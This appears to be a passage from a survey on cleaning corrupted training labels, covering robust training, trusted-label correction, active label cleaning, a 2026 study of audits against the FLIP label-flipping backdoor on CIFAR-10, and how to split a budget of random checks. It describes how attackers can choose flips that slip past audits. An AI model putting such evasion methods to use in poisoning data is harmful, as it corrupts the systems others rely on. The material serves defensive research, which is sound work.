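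Liu and colleagues try to limit the harm from wrong labels without identifying them. In each training step, their method drops the examples whose predicted probabilities are farthest from their labels and averages the gradients of the rest. Changing a label alters only one factor of an example's gradient, the part that comes from the loss, so a wrong label that isn't dropped has a limited effect. They prove that even if the wrong labels are chosen by an attacker, training reaches a point where the gradient on the correct labels is small, on the order of the corruption rate. They hypothesize, but do not prove, that such a model also predicts well. With two classes, their method ranks examples in the same order as the logistic loss, so it drops the same ones as a filter that removes the examples with the highest loss.

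### Estimating the corruption from trusted labels

A small set of trusted labels can reveal how the other labels went wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, use one in three steps:

1. They train a network on the untrusted labels.
2. They run it on the trusted examples of each class and average its predictions. If it calls trusted cats "dog" with an average probability of 30%, they estimate that 30% of cats carry the label "dog". These estimates form a table with one row per true class.
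3. They train a second network. On untrusted examples, they use the table to convert its prediction of the true class into a prediction of the recorded label, and compare that with the label. On trusted examples, they compare its prediction directly.

Correcting labels with the help of trusted examples works even when most labels are wrong, as long as they are wrong in a regular way. If every cat were labeled "dog" and every dog "truck", the labels would be as informative as correct ones to anyone who knew the mapping. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues changed labels in each class to those of one other class, at rates from 0% to 100%. With 5% of the data trusted (2,500 labels), the average error over these rates was 6.6%, compared with 53.3% for a network without correction and 39.6% for one trained only on the trusted examples. Correction helped much less when a weak classifier had supplied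 the labels and only 1% were trusted, reducing the error from 28.3% to 26.9%.

Hendrycks and colleagues did not test flips that an attacker chose, and their table can't describe an attack on one kind of message. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 messages are spam, and the attacker marks all 400 pill advertisements "good". The table then shows 10% of spam labelled "good", but the rate for pill advertisements is 100%, so the second network still fits their labels best by treating them as good mail. If 5% of the data is trusted, there are about 20 correctly labelled pill advertisements and 380 flipped ones, and the network fits them best by giving pill advertisements a spam probability of about 6%.

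### Ranking labels for human checking

People can correct labels that no automatic rule should touch, but their time is limited. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank examples so that annotators see the clearest errors first. An example's score is the loss of its current label minus the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model is unsure. With the probabilities from the start of this section, the scores are:

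| Message | Label | Loss | Entropy | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pill advertisement (98% spam) | "good", flipped | 3.91 | 0.10 | 3.81 |
| Borderline spam (60% spam) | "good", flipped | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Pill advertisement | "spam" | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |
| Borderline spam | "spam" | 0.51 | 0.67 | −0.16 |

Annotators label the top example one after another until one label has a majority, and then move to the next example. Subtracting the entropy saves money because people disagree about ambiguous examples, which therefore need more votes.

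Bernhardt and colleagues simulated this on the CIFAR-10 test images, which had about 51 human labels each, and on 26,684 chest X-rays. Checking labels in the order a standard network ranked them got 90% of the labels right with 2.5 times fewer new labels than random checking on CIFAR-10 and 3 times fewer on the X-rays. Their best result was about four times fewer.

They also tried a common active-learning score, which favours examples near the decision boundary. It corrected far fewer labels for the same money but improved the classifier almost as much, raising accuracy from 64.1% to 68.3%, compared with 68.4% for their own score. Each correction near the boundary apparently helped the classifier more. Checking the conspicuous labels first is therefore better for cleaning a data set, but the choice seems to matter less if the operator only wants a better classifier.

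The errors in these simulations did not come from an attacker. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that a model can learn errors that follow a consistent pattern and then fail to flag them. They suggest that random checking may be better if wrong labels outnumber correct ones on average.

### A 2026 comparison of label audits

An October 2026 preprint, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tests several of these ideas against FLIP, the backdoor attack that changes only labels. Dey and Islam flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels (3%), deleted the images that each audit ranked most suspicious, and retrained the network. They first asked which description of the images an audit should use to judge similarity.

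An audit's score is the chance that it ranks a random flipped label as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 50%. When the attack aimed to make a classifier label dogs as cats, a nearest-neighbour check scored 55% using features from a network trained on the flipped labels, because that network had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats. The same check scored 97% using features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels.

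Ranking images by their loss under the network trained on the flipped labels also did poorly. Catching 90% of the flips this way meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images, well over half of the data set. An audit that compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average for every class meant deleting 2,082 to catch the same share.

A high detection score did not guarantee a safe model. Each audit below used DINOv2 features and deleted the same number of images, about 6% of the data. Confident Learning is a standard method for finding labels that contradict a model's predictions on held-out data.

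| Audit | Backdoor success, truck to deer | Backdoor success, dog to cat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Class averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |

On dogs and cats, Confident Learning had a slightly better detection score than the class averages (95.9% against 95.1%) but left more than twice as much of the attack in place. This is possible because the score covers the whole ranking, while only the images at the top are deleted.

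Dey and Islam also measured the trade-off between damage and detection. Any truck in the training set relabelled "deer" would have had a different label from most of its neighbours. When they allowed only flips for which at least a tenth of the neighbours already had the new label, the truck attack's success fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. Dogs and cats look more alike, and 265 dogs could be relabelled "cat" and still match at least half of their neighbours. The true number of such dogs is probably higher, because flipping several images in the same region makes each flip harder to detect. The dog attack weakened gradually as the limit tightened.

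An attacker who knew the audit could evade it. When the attacker chose flips to get past the class averages, that audit caught 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour check caught 58.5%. However, these flips were much less effective. Judging by the reported differences, they made the learner classify between about 18% and 29% of dogs as cats even without an audit, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack. This attacker chose only which labels to flip and not what to change them to, so a more thorough one might do better.

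These results come from one data set and one type of network, and DINOv2 had already seen many photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Medical scans or word counts might not form such clear neighbourhoods. Dey and Islam tested only deletion, not the adversarial training that Bal and colleagues proposed in 2025, which makes the classifier more robust without trying to identify which original labels are wrong.

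### Dividing 100 trusted checks

An attacker who knows how labels are ranked for checking can try to evade the checks. Random checks, like the random part of a mixed query strategy, prevent this because there is no ranking to exploit. Suppose an operator can have a trusted person check 100 labels. Of 10,000 messages, 8,000 are easy and 2,000 are borderline, and honest readers mislabel 20% of the borderline ones. The table shows the chance that random checks find at least one flipped label among the easy messages. In the 5% column, the attacker flips the labels of all 400 pill advertisements.

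| Checks on easy messages | Finds a flip if 10% are flipped | Finds a flip if 5% are flipped | Borderline errors corrected with the other checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 18 |
| 30 | 96% | 79% | 14 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92% | 10 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% | 0 |

Increasing the number of checks on easy messages from 10 to 30 makes an attack at the 10% level hard to miss, but corrects about four fewer borderline labels. Another 20 checks add little unless the attack is smaller. Thirty checks would correct only about three of 800 flipped labels, so they are useful for showing when a wider audit is worth paying for.

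Honest readers also sometimes mislabel easy messages. If they do so 1% of the time, an operator who raises the alarm at two or more wrong labels in 30 will detect the 10% attack 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 4%.

If the attacker flips 10% of the borderline labels instead, the share of wrong labels there rises only from 20% to 26%. In 70 checks, the operator would expect to find about 18 errors instead of 14, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even an operator who knew the exact error rate without an attack would need about 300 checks to detect this attack with similar reliability, ten times as many as for the easy messages.
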